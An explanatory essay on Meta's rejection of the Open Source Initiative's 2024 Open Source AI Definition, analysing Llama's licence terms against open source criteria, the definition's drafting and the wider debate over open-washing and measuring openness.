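# Meta's Rejection of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024

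## What "open source" meant, and what Llama's licences allow

On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit, published the first version of its Open Source AI Definition, a standard for which AI systems should be called open source. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had been calling Llama, its family of large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text), open source for more than a year. Llama did not meet the standard, and Meta rejected the definition the same day. The dispute had begun in July 2023 over the licence of Llama 2, and most of OSI's complaints concern clauses in that licence and its successors.

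### Source code, weights and the Open Source Definition

Programmers write software as source code, but a computer often runs a compiled version, which people can hardly read or alter. Anyone who has only the compiled version depends on its maker for every change. Since 1998, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained the Open Source Definition (OSD), ten criteria it uses to approve software licences. Access to the code is only one of the ten. OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) also requires that a licence let people pass the software on, sell it as part of a larger collection, modify it and distribute the result, and that the code come in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes.

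Points 5 and 6 matter most for Llama. Point 5 bars discrimination against any person or group. OSI explains in its notes that this keeps the widest range of people eligible to contribute. Under the same note, a licence may remind users that they must obey export law, but it may not include those restrictions as its own terms. Point 6 bars restrictions on using the program in a specific field, such as business or genetic research, which OSI says is meant to prevent terms that exclude commercial users. Point 7 is also relevant because it gives the same rights to everyone who receives a copy, without a further licence.

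A language model has source code too, but what it can do depends mostly on its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer discloses the training data and code. According to an Open Source Initiative explainer, such releases typically leave out the training code, the training data, and a full account of where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. But they cannot rebuild it, and they will struggle to trace a fault back to the training data. In this respect weights are closer to a compiled program than to source code, although fine-tuning a model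 is far easier than changing a compiled program.

Whether Llama is open source is therefore a question both about its components and about its terms. The licences settle the terms.

### Llama 2 and OSI's objection

Meta had licensed the first LLaMA for research only, as VentureBeat's *Facebook parent Meta unveils LLaMA 2 open-source AI model for commercial use* noted. On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 as the next generation of its "open source large language model", free for research and commercial use, and released the weights and starter code. The announcement mentioned a policy prohibiting certain uses, but not that the largest companies would need Meta's permission.

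The Open Source Initiative (OSI) first objected in a post on 20 July 2023, two days after the release, according to a correspondent quoted in Jonathan (2024), *Re: Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition"*, a message to a Debian mailing list. In the post, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, OSI welcomed the wider access but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It cited points 5 and 6. OSI did not dispute that Meta might want to hold back competitors, but said that a company that does so cannot call the licence open source. In The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023), Stephen O'Grady, an analyst of software licensing, likened the situation to Linux, the open source operating system, being open to everyone except people who worked at Facebook.

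OSI's case had a weakness, because the OSD is about software. OSI itself wrote "even assuming" that the term "open source" could apply to a language model. In the same post, it said it was organising a series of events to work out what "open" should mean for AI.

### The threshold of 700 million users

Section 2 of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), the clause that drew most attention, applies to any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Such a company must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion", and has no rights under the agreement until Meta grants one. Meta has kept the clause in every Llama licence since, up to and including Llama 4, changing only the version name.

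The count happens once per version, and for Llama 2 the relevant month was June 2023. As the licence is worded, a company that later passes 700 million users keeps its rights to the version it has but faces a new count when Meta releases the next one. The licence also includes an exception for anyone who receives Llama from a licensee as part of a finished product.

Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, considered which companies the licence's user threshold might affect. Snapchat had reached 750 million users that year, a forecast put TikTok at 834.3 million, and WeChat had reached 700 million in 2016. A Gartner analyst read the clause as a way to stop large competitors from benefiting from Meta's work. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, was less concerned. He accepted that Llama 2 was not fully open source but considered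 it far more open than any comparable model of recent years, and noted that even ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million users.

Lambert makes a fair point about practical effect, but the clause still fails point 5 of the OSD, which protects "any person or group of persons" and makes no exception for small or wealthy groups. It arguably also fails point 7, because it requires some recipients to obtain an additional licence.

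### Forbidden uses

Every Llama licence since Llama 2 also binds users to an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to break the law or violate other people's rights, to assist activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm, or to deceive others, for instance by presenting the model's output as written by a human. It also requires them to tell end users about known dangers of their system. The activities it lists under bodily harm include military and nuclear applications, espionage, weapons, controlled substances, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. By Llama 3.2, Meta had also forbidden users to remove safety measures or enable functions that it had disabled.

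Meta does not limit the infrastructure item to dangerous uses, although its place under a heading about death and bodily harm could support that reading. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company that wants help managing a city's grid. Meta says the company may not use Llama for this, without asking whether the use would be dangerous, but may use it for work unrelated to running the grid. Meta also invites researchers and government agencies with a prohibited use in mind to write in, and decides case by case.

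This is the plainest conflict with point 6. Running a power grid, working in defence and driving a crane are all lawful fields of endeavour. OSI argued in 2023 that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. Its example was Linux, which came to be used in medical devices and rockets because no licence term prevented it. OSI also objected to the duty to obey the law, asking what happens where laws conflict or are unjust. This objection follows from the note on point 5, because the Llama licences make compliance with "trade compliance laws" a term of the contract, and Meta can end the licence and require the user to delete the model if the user breaches it.

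### Outputs and names

Meta has loosened one of its terms. The Llama 2 licence forbade using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Developers often want to do this by having a strong model write examples for training a smaller one. Llama 3, released in April 2024, kept the ban, but Meta dropped it three months later with Llama 3.1. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows the change in a line-by-line comparison. The ban made the earlier licences fail point 6, because building language models is a field of endeavour. Meta's FAQ says the old licences barred training any AI model on Llama's output, but the clause mentions only large language models.

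Meta replaced the ban with a naming requirement. Llama 2 had asked distributors only to pass on the licence and keep a copyright notice. With the Llama 3 licence, Meta (2024) introduced a badge, "Built with Meta Llama 3", and required developers who used Llama 3 to make a model and then distributed it to begin the model's name with "Llama 3". Since Llama 3.1, the badge has read "Built with Llama", the required prefix has been "Llama", and the naming rule has also covered models trained on Llama's output. A developer who trains a new model from scratch, partly on text that Llama generated, must therefore begin its name with "Llama", even though the model contains none of Meta's weights.

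These duties do not breach points 5 and 6 of the OSD, since they apply to everyone and exclude no field of use. Point 4 lets an author require modified versions to carry a different name from the original, so that users know whose work they have. Meta's rule does the opposite by attaching Meta's brand to other people's work. This is unusual, but the case against Llama does not depend on it.

### The exclusion of the European Union

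The newest restriction arrived with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. It is easy to miss because it appears at the end of the use policy, not in the licence itself. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* does not grant the basic rights to use, copy, modify and distribute Meta's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. End users of a product that incorporates such a model are exempt. The policies for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 repeat the clause, while Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has no such restriction.

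In a later post, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative described the newer licences as "excluding any persons in the European Union from using the model without explanation". That description is broader than the licence text. The clause does not apply to end users or to text-only models, and a Meta representative confirmed the latter for Llama 3.3 70B in reply to a user, ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*. The clause also depends on where a person lives or a company is based, so according to Meta's FAQ, a firm based outside the EU may sell products containing the models in Europe and have staff in a European office work on them. Access may have been restricted more crudely in practice, since Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, found a notice on the download pages that Meta had disallowed access in the EU.

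The policy gives no reason for the exclusion, so "without explanation" is accurate. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributed the exclusion to concerns about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and to Meta's continuing difficulties with European regulators over training on public posts. OSI also wrote that all the restrictions of the earlier licences remained, but Meta had lifted the ban on using outputs for training with Llama 3.1.

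The clause still fails point 5, whether it covers one model or all of them, because withholding rights from people who live in the EU discriminates against a group of persons. Its scope has also grown without any change in wording. Llama 3.2 included small text-only models that Europeans could use, but both models that Meta released as Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, accept images, so the clause applies to both.

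### The Free Software Foundation's assessment

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the US nonprofit behind the older idea of free software, reached a similar verdict. It judges licences by whether users have four freedoms, rather than by the OSD. The first, "freedom 0", is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In January 2025 the FSF published a review of the Llama 3.1 licence, which Slashdot (2025) quoted in *FSF: Meta's License for Its Llama 3.1 AI Model*. The FSF told people not to use the licence or any software released under it. Its main complaint was that the licence gives a private company powers that belong to democratically elected legislatures. It added that the licence does not address the specific problems that machine learning raises for users' freedom.

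Meta says the restrictions help to prevent misuse, and many people will find it hard to object to a ban on fraud or human trafficking. But those acts are already crimes, and the licence adds only that an offender may lose the right to use Llama. The policy makes more difference to lawful uses, such as those involving the power grid, where Meta alone decides what to forbid. In April 2026, the FSF judged licences that others had written expressly to prevent harm the same way it had judged Llama's, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*.

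### One model, three companies

Suppose that three companies want to use Llama 4 under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), which took effect on 5 April 2025.

The first is a startup in Toronto with thirty thousand users, building an assistant that reads photographs of invoices. The startup may download the weights, fine-tune them and sell the product without paying Meta, and it owns the changes it makes. It must display "Built with Llama", supply a copy of the licence and, if it releases its fine-tuned model, begin the model's name with "Llama". It may sell the assistant to an electricity company's accounts department but not adapt it to run the grid. If it sues Meta for infringing its patents through Llama, its licence ends on the day it files.

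A rival social platform had 800 million monthly users in March 2025. It may not use the weights, even for internal testing, without Meta's permission, which Meta can refuse without giving a reason. Setting up a small subsidiary would not avoid this requirement, because the count includes affiliates. The platform may still buy the startup's finished assistant for its accounts department.

The third company is an engineering firm in Munich with fifty employees. It is far below the threshold, but Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives it no right to download, modify or distribute the model, because Llama 4 is multimodal and the firm has its principal place of business in the EU. It too may use the startup's assistant as an end user. If it doesn't need to work with images, it may use Llama 3.3 70B instead, on much the same terms as the startup. A sister company in the United States could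 build on Llama 4, as long as the Munich firm took no part in the work. The startup could also open an office in Munich and have its developers there download, modify and distribute Llama 4.

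## The definition of October 2024 and Meta's answer

### Why OSI wanted a separate definition

The OSD was enough to show what was wrong with Llama's terms, but it did not settle which parts of a model a developer has to release. Point 2 asks for source code in the "preferred form" for making changes, but the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says nobody had a clear answer to what that form is for an AI system. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, explained in MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can’t agree on what open-source AI means* (2024) that source code is all anyone needs to change a program, but changing a model may require the weights, the training data, the data preparation code or the training code, depending on the change.

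The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on the definition in 2022 and planned to finish in 2025. According to OSI's account of the drafting, the partners it consulted thought this too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would become a generic term in the meantime, and that EU regulators would write their own definition. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required that the definition have the support of people who build, deploy, use and are affected by AI, and that some existing systems meet it.

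Participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa drafted the general principles in late 2023. In February 2024 four groups of volunteers each took one system (Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV) and voted on which components a person would need to use, study, modify and share it. They rated the code for training and running the model, its architecture and its parameters as required, but training datasets only as "maybe required". OSI acknowledged that it had drawn the line between "likely" and "maybe" required arbitrarily, to have a hypothesis to test.

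Two Meta employees were in the Llama 2 group. One of them, Jonathan Torres, Meta's associate general counsel for AI and open source, told MIT Technology Review in March 2024 that the company supported OSI's effort and would continue to take part. Meta thus helped draft the definition it later rejected, though this did not commit it to the result. Some companies complained to OSI that the pace had left them no time to form an official position.

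### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) starts from four freedoms adapted from the Free Software Foundation's. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. These freedoms are of little use to someone who lacks the system's materials, so the definition requires access to the preferred form for making modifications and specifies what that form contains.

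The first component is data information, a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get whatever is public or for sale. The second is the complete code used to train and run the system, including the training settings. The third is the parameters, which may include checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

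These requirements still apply when a developer releases only part of a system under a narrower name. "Open source weights" must also come with the data information and code used to produce them, so an open-weight model released without that information and code does not meet the definition, even if its licence places no restrictions on anyone.

OSI requires approved licences for the code, but only approved "terms" for the parameters and data information. It chose the looser word because it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers parameters, so developers may need another legal instrument. The terms must still guarantee all four freedoms, and they can also require people to release modified versions under the same conditions, as some software licences do.

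### Training data that a developer may withhold

The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data. In its answers to questions, the Open Source Initiative sorts data into four classes according to the legal limits on sharing it:

| Class | What others may do with the data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, keep, modify and reshare it | Share it |
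| Public | Inspect it for as long as it remains available | Disclose it and where to find it |
| Obtainable | Get it from a third party, possibly for a fee | Disclose it and where to get it |
| Unshareable | Nothing, for example because it contains personal information | Describe it in detail |

The rule for open data is stricter than the text of the definition, which requires only a list of public data and where to obtain it.

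OSI gives a technical and a legal reason for exempting unshareable data. It argues that training data is not source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data. Fine-tuning supports this, though the argument is weaker for anyone who wants to study why a model behaves as it does. The legal reason is that laws that allow a developer to train on data often forbid sharing it. Privacy law protects medical records, for instance, and a text in the public domain in one country may still be under copyright in another. A rule requiring publication would limit open source AI to the small field where all data is open. Under OSI's rule, a hospital that receives a medical model gets a description of the training data precise enough to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients, but not the original patient records.

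Some critics consider this exception far too lax, but *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a lawyers' blog post from Wolters Kluwer, calls the duty to describe data "rather expansive" and notes that it has no exception for trade secrets. That matters for a company like Meta, which could withhold data it has no right to share but would still have to describe it.

### Which models passed

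Between May and July 2024, volunteers tested drafts of the definition on thirteen AI systems that their makers described as open. The Open Source Initiative lists five models that passed: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. Three more, BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon, would probably pass if their makers changed the licences or other legal terms. Llama 2, Grok from Elon Musk's X, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

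OSI says these results "are not certifications of any kind", and the way it obtained them supports this. Most reviewers could not finish because they could not find the documents that set out the terms for each component. In the forum thread that opens with OSI's *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, the two Google employees who reviewed OLMo wrote that they did not feel equipped to judge whether non-software licences complied. When a participant asked for examples of skilled people rebuilding a system from the required components, the answer was that without the documents nobody could properly test whether the components were sufficient.

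The Open Source Initiative also lists reviewers with ties to the systems they reviewed. The two Meta employees were among the four reviewers of Llama 2, three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI, and LLM360 certified itself. OSI's published lists contain no verdict on Arctic, OpenCV or Viking, three of the thirteen systems.

Another weakness of the exercise as evidence about Llama is that OSI already expected Llama to fail. OSI framed the exercise as a check on whether a draft definition that did not require training datasets would include Pythia and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama. This is a reasonable way to test whether a definition does what OSI intended, but Llama's failure adds little to what anyone could learn by reading its licence.

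### The exchange of October 2024

Meta had objected to the definition before it was final. OSI issued a draft on 22 August 2024, and The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* reported that Meta disliked the draft's all-or-nothing test. The company appeared to favour a spectrum of openness, given the cost and complexity of building large models. It also argued that only a few models complied and that none was state of the art. Maffulli accused Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of "bullying the industry to follow his lead".

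In October Maffulli complained to the Financial Times that Meta was "polluting" the term open source. *OSI Calls Out Meta for its Misleading 'Open Source' AI Models* (Rudra, 2024) summarised the interview on 18 October. Maffulli feared that companies such as Meta would turn "open source" into a generic term and define it to their own advantage at a time when the European Commission and other bodies were promoting open technology. According to Mobile World Live's *Meta Platforms under fire over open source AI branding*, he also said that Google and Microsoft had stopped calling their models open source but that talks with Meta had not had the same result. Meta told the Financial Times that existing definitions for software did not capture the complexities of current AI models, and promised to work with the industry on "new definitions".

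OSI released its definition on 28 October, at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh. The announcement (Open Source Initiative, 2024) included support from EleutherAI and from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla conceded the definition's position on training data might not be perfect, but thought insisting on a standard no developer would meet could backfire.

Meta rejected the definition the same day. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said, and defining it was difficult because previous definitions did not cover the complexities of rapidly advancing models. The spokesperson added that Meta agreed with OSI on many things but not on this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reported that Meta would continue to work with OSI and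 other industry groups.

Much of this repeated what Meta had told the Financial Times, except that Meta now criticized "previous" definitions rather than definitions "for software". It did so on the day OSI published a definition written for AI. Meta made no specific objection to the new text in the statement as reported.

Reporters and analysts offered other explanations of Meta's motives. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta cites safety as its reason for withholding training data, but doubted that this was the only reason. It suggested that Meta wanted to keep quiet about copyrighted material while publishers and authors were suing it, and cited a New York Times report that Meta had acknowledged internally that Llama's training data included such material. It also said Meta had almost certainly used Facebook and Instagram posts, including some shared only with users' contacts, but gave no source.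 Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, predicted that Meta would never release a model that met the definition, because rivals could then use it for free. The user threshold in the licence gives his explanation some support, and the copyright explanation is also plausible, but Meta offered neither on 28 October.

### Meta's argument, step by step

In its statement, Meta implied that OSI's definition cannot settle whether Llama is open source, because older definitions of open source do not fit AI models and nobody has agreed on a new one.

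OSI accepts a good deal of the first premise. On the page introducing *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, one reason it gives for the new definition is that the traditional view of open source code and licences cannot guarantee the four freedoms when applied to AI components. But the problem is mainly with point 2 of the software definition, on the materials a developer must release. Points 5 and 6 need no adjustment, because anyone can tell whether a licence excludes certain companies or uses without deciding what counts as a model's source code. As OSI noted in 2023, the Llama 2 licence also covers code that Meta released with the weights, and the software definition applies to that code without changes.

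The second premise was true in October 2024 and is still true. The EU's AI Act has its own description of open source AI, and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades models in three tiers, as Wolters Kluwer explains. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, criticised OSI's "one size fits all" approach and wanted a spectrum. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell wrote in *Open Source When We Say So* (2024) that the controversy before the release had already disproved any claim to consensus, and that OSI had implied others would follow by advertising the "first" definition in the industry. Mozilla, one of the definition's supporters, published its own framework, *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, in August 2026. OSI has reopened the discussion with public gatherings on the definition's future, which it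 announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

The fiercest arguments, however, concerned training data, and much of the disagreement has little to do with Llama's licence. Some developers do want licences that restrict use, so OSI board member Pamela Chestek went too far when she said that nobody disputed the principles, only how to implement them. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports her remark, made at a public session the day after the release. Still, the rival texts are close on the basic freedoms. The AI Act also requires terms that allow people to access, use, modify and distribute a model, and Wolters Kluwer found this similar to OSI's test.

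Meta's preference for a spectrum is a more serious objection than its statement of 28 October. Llama gives outsiders far more than a model available only through a company's website, and a pass-or-fail test does not reflect that difference. Roman Shaposhnik, who took part in the drafting for the Apache Software Foundation, pointed to the many developers adapting Llama 2 and asked MIT Technology Review what to call it: "Is it half-open? Is it ajar?" Meta was also right that few models complied, and none of the five that passed competed with the leading commercial models of 2024. This is a reason to doubt how useful the definition would be, but it does not show that Llama meets it. A scale with intermediate grades would also need a separate name for each, such as "open-weight", rather than one name for all of them.

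Meta's conclusion is correct in one respect, because OSI has no power to stop a company calling its product open source, as Axios observed. Mitchell also found a problem in the definition's wording, which requires "OSI-approved" terms and licences instead of simply open ones. A system released in full under a new licence that lets anyone do anything would not qualify until OSI approved the licence. Under the software definition, a licence could be open source without that approval. This is a good reason to be wary of OSI's authority, but it does not help the case for Llama, whose licence failed because of its terms.

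Even without a single definition of open source AI, some uses of the term are incorrect. To defend its use, Meta needed to name a reasonable definition that Llama meets, but it named none in its statement. If the term's meaning was unsettled, Meta also had no firm basis for advertising Llama as open source.

### OSI's reply that the licence fails anyway

In a post published after the Free Software Foundation's review of January 2025, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote that there was "no need to bring up" the OSAID to evaluate Llama 3, since its licences already fail points 5 and 6 of the software definition. Chestek had already made this argument at the session in Raleigh. If a system comes with a commercial limitation, she said, "that's just not open source", and nobody needs to check what the developer disclosed about its data. OSI also complained that some critics of the OSAID were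 mixing up their objections to it with Meta's use of the term "open source", and said that its dispute with Meta was older than the OSAID.

The older standard can still rule out a licence, even though OSI wrote the OSAID because it considered that standard insufficient for AI. OSI added requirements for data information and code because a licence that satisfies points 5 and 6 may still leave people without the materials they need to change a model. But if a licence fails those points, it denies some people the right to use the model, and publishing more data would not restore that right.

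"Open source" had an established meaning from its history in software, and the freedom to use a program for any purpose was central to it. Meta could still reply that the OSD was written for software, but that argument would be stronger if Meta had chosen a new term.

### The safety case for restricting use

Meta has a substantive reason for some of its restrictions, which is to limit misuse. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta does not answer yes or no to the question "Are Llama models open source?" It instead describes a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with "responsibility and protections in place to help address potential misuse". The Llama 2 use policy likewise begins with a commitment to "safe and fair use".

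According to another answer in the FAQ, Meta cannot see what people put into Llama or what it produces once they have downloaded it. This helps explain why a developer might want such terms. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but once it gives away the weights it has little control beyond the licence. Yet Meta can hardly enforce the licence against misuse it cannot see. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argued that the rules had not stopped people using the models for a wide range of illegal and harmful purposes, that users could remove the models' built-in limits in minutes, and that Meta's additional safety software was an optional download. The rules may still deter law-abiding companies, which have more to lose from breaking a contract.

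Safety also explains only part of the licence. A ban on helping to make weapons addresses misuse, but the user threshold and the exclusion of EU companies do not, because a company's size and location do not show how it intends to use a model.

Many other developers also want to limit how their models are used. In 2022 a group of researchers introduced Responsible AI Licenses, which resemble open source licences but can forbid particular uses. Danish Contractor, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that he would hate to see his work used in harmful ways. Contractor and colleagues found such licences on 28% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

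The Open Source Initiative (OSI) calls responsible development and use "a separate conversation" from the definition, and says that nothing in the definition prevents a developer from following ethical principles. Asked about the uses of open source software, Maffulli said, "It's not our job." Zuzanna Warso of the nonprofit Open Future, who took part in the drafting, called the idea that technology is neutral a myth, and suspected that the open source movement needs that myth to hold together. According to Brockmeier, an official from the US cybersecurity agency CISA said at the board's session that the software definition helped him argue for open source in government as a way of reducing risk, but that the new one did not mention risk.

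These are fair criticisms of OSI's priorities, but they do not support Meta's claim to the name "open source". A developer who believes a model is too dangerous to release without conditions can impose conditions and call the model something else. Google did so in February 2024, when it released its Gemma models with a list of prohibited uses and described them as "open" rather than "open source".

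## The dispute over open-washing

### Restrictive terms and missing components

Critics often accuse Meta of open-washing, which means calling a product open source when its terms or missing components do not justify the name. Google avoided this charge by calling Gemma "open" rather than "open source". Lawyers writing for Wolters Kluwer distinguish two grounds for the charge. The licence may restrict who can use the model or for what purpose, or the developer may withhold some components, such as the training data.

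A company can publish a model's weights under an unrestricted licence but disclose nothing about the training data, or it can publish all its data and code but allow only research use. Meta restricts who may use Llama and also withholds components. It could fix the licence by deleting a few clauses, but a proper account of the training data might help the publishers and authors who have sued it.

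In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) of Radboud University explained that a company can call its model "open source" and release only the weights, gaining a reputation for transparency without the scientific and legal scrutiny that full disclosure would invite. They compared this with fair trade coffee, a grassroots standard that multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé adopted and, in the researchers' view, diluted. They also argued that open-washing draws funding away from smaller projects that are genuinely open. This is plausible but harder to demonstrate than their claim that companies gain publicity, which they supported with headlines in Wired and Fortune that repeated Meta's description of Llama 3.

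The term "open-washing" implies deception, which does not fit every partial release. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's models, found that users there judge openness mainly by what they can do with the weights. They know they could never afford to retrain a large model, so the full training pipeline is of little use to them. The study calls for more precise accusations of open-washing, but still considers misuse of the term "open source" worth guarding against. Its findings apply more to missing components than to licences, because a user who does not need the training data may still work for a company that the licence excludes.

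### How researchers have measured openness

The most recent ranking is the European Open Source AI Index, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse designed. The version of 27 August 2026 lists 123 entries, apparently from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, is first and the Swiss model Apertus is second. Llama 4 is 86th, Llama 2 is 103rd and Llama 3 is 117th. Two other Meta models, the speech recogniser Omnilingual ASR and the small language model MobileLLM, are 16th and 17th, so Meta releases some models far more openly than Llama.

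The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry gives the reasons. Meta publishes code for running the model but not for training it. It describes the main training data only as "a mix of publicly available, licensed data and information from Meta's products and services", including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its chatbot. For Llama 2, Meta had said it used no data from its own products. It discloses nothing about Llama 4's fine-tuning data beyond an assurance of quality. The reviewers found no scientific paper, but they were satisfied with the model card, the standard summary of a model's design and test results. Anyone who wants the weights must accept the licence and provide personal information.

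The index grew out of a survey in which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers called them open. They judged each on 14 dimensions, including training data, weights, code, scientific papers and licence, and gave one point for open, half a point for partial and none for closed. OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat ranked highest. Models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low, and roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little besides weights.

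Every dimension counts equally, so the licence contributes only one point in 14, and a model can score well despite restrictions on its users. BloomZ's weights carry a Responsible AI License that forbids certain uses, which OSI's definition would not allow. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores licences separately from disclosure. Its *Openness Index Methodology* lets a model earn three points for each of six components and adds them together, so generous disclosure can still make up for restrictive terms. Neither total shows whether a model meets OSI's definition of open source.

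Companies are also disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their main models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Meta lost 29 points, half its score. Of the six companies in all three editions, it ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. The index had new indicators in 2025, so less disclosure may not explain the whole fall. Comparisons between companies within 2025 are more reliable. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 that year, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, although all five release the weights of their main models.

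Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found a similar trend in Hugging Face downloads. Their annotators examined 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which accounted for about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, when open-weight models overtook what the study calls truly open source models. Part of the change must come from the shift in downloads from small text classifiers to large generative models. The study also sorts models by data disclosure, not licence, so its "truly open source" group may include some whose terms OSI would reject.

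Even a model labelled with an approved licence may not include the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models whose makers had labelled them with standard permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the text. Without it, users cannot be sure what rights they have. "Washing" is a strong word for an omission that may be careless. Meta does supply its licence.

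Widder, West and Whittaker's *Open (For Business)* (2023) found that "open" and "open source", when applied to AI, were often "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor". The version Nature published in 2024, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argued that such claims often overlook that a few companies dominate large-scale AI, and often wrongly apply ideas from open source software to AI systems. Meta could cite the second point, since it also complained that older definitions do not fit AI, but Widder and colleagues use it to question companies' claims to openness.

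### The objection that training data is source code

Some of OSI's harshest critics thought its definition was too lenient on companies. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "terrible" eleven days after its release, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024). He argued that training data is a neural network's source code, because the network gets its behaviour from training, so a definition that lets developers keep the data secret lets them keep the source secret. He suggested the name "open weights" for models whose training data is secret, and suspected that industry had co-opted OSI. Luca Antiga of the software company Lightning AI made the same objection in BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024), and predicted that businesses would add their own conditions about data to OSI's.

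The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replied in *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* that people don't program a model the way they program the Linux kernel. Developers can read the kernel's code and reliably rebuild the same program from it, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training, which even its makers struggle to repeat. This shows that training data is not exactly like source code, but Schneier's argument can still hold if the comparison is looser. In Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller pointed out that "open source" can apply to AI only by analogy, and that the training data is then the component most like a source. They nevertheless thought OSI's choice was right for developers.

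Maffulli replied in the comments under Schneier's post. He denied that the definition allows secret data and said that a developer must release "all the data that one can legally share". His reply, like OSI's FAQ, goes further than the definition's text, and critics can fairly call that discrepancy confusing. Schneier granted that OSI had a point about medical data that nobody may share. Their remaining disagreement was partly about names, and "open weights" would be too narrow a term for a system that also comes with its training code and a full description of its data.

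### OSI's authority and the case for a spectrum

Kyle Mitchell objected to the words "OSI-approved" because they leave the decision to OSI. He noted that OSI had for years refused to approve some software licences that met its own definition, because they duplicated existing ones. He allowed that the drafters may have written the phrase without thinking, and he had deliberately stayed out of the drafting. He also doubted that a "vague marketing term" needs a referee, and observed that disapproval had not made Meta or OpenAI change their language. Amanda Brock, head of the British industry body OpenUK, told ITPro that the definition was splitting the open source community, and questioned whether OSI should be writing one at all.

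Carlo Piana, the chair of OSI's board, called the process thorough, inclusive and fair, according to BigDATAwire. Even if he was right, the process ended without agreement, as Mitchell said.

Other critics want openness measured in degrees. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites research by Paris and colleagues that identified 98 distinct concepts of openness in different domains. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Irene Solaiman's scheme, which has six levels from fully closed to fully open. Open Future thought tiers would have been the easiest way to settle the dispute over data. It regretted that OSI, which wanted to make clear which systems comply, had insisted on a pass-or-fail test.

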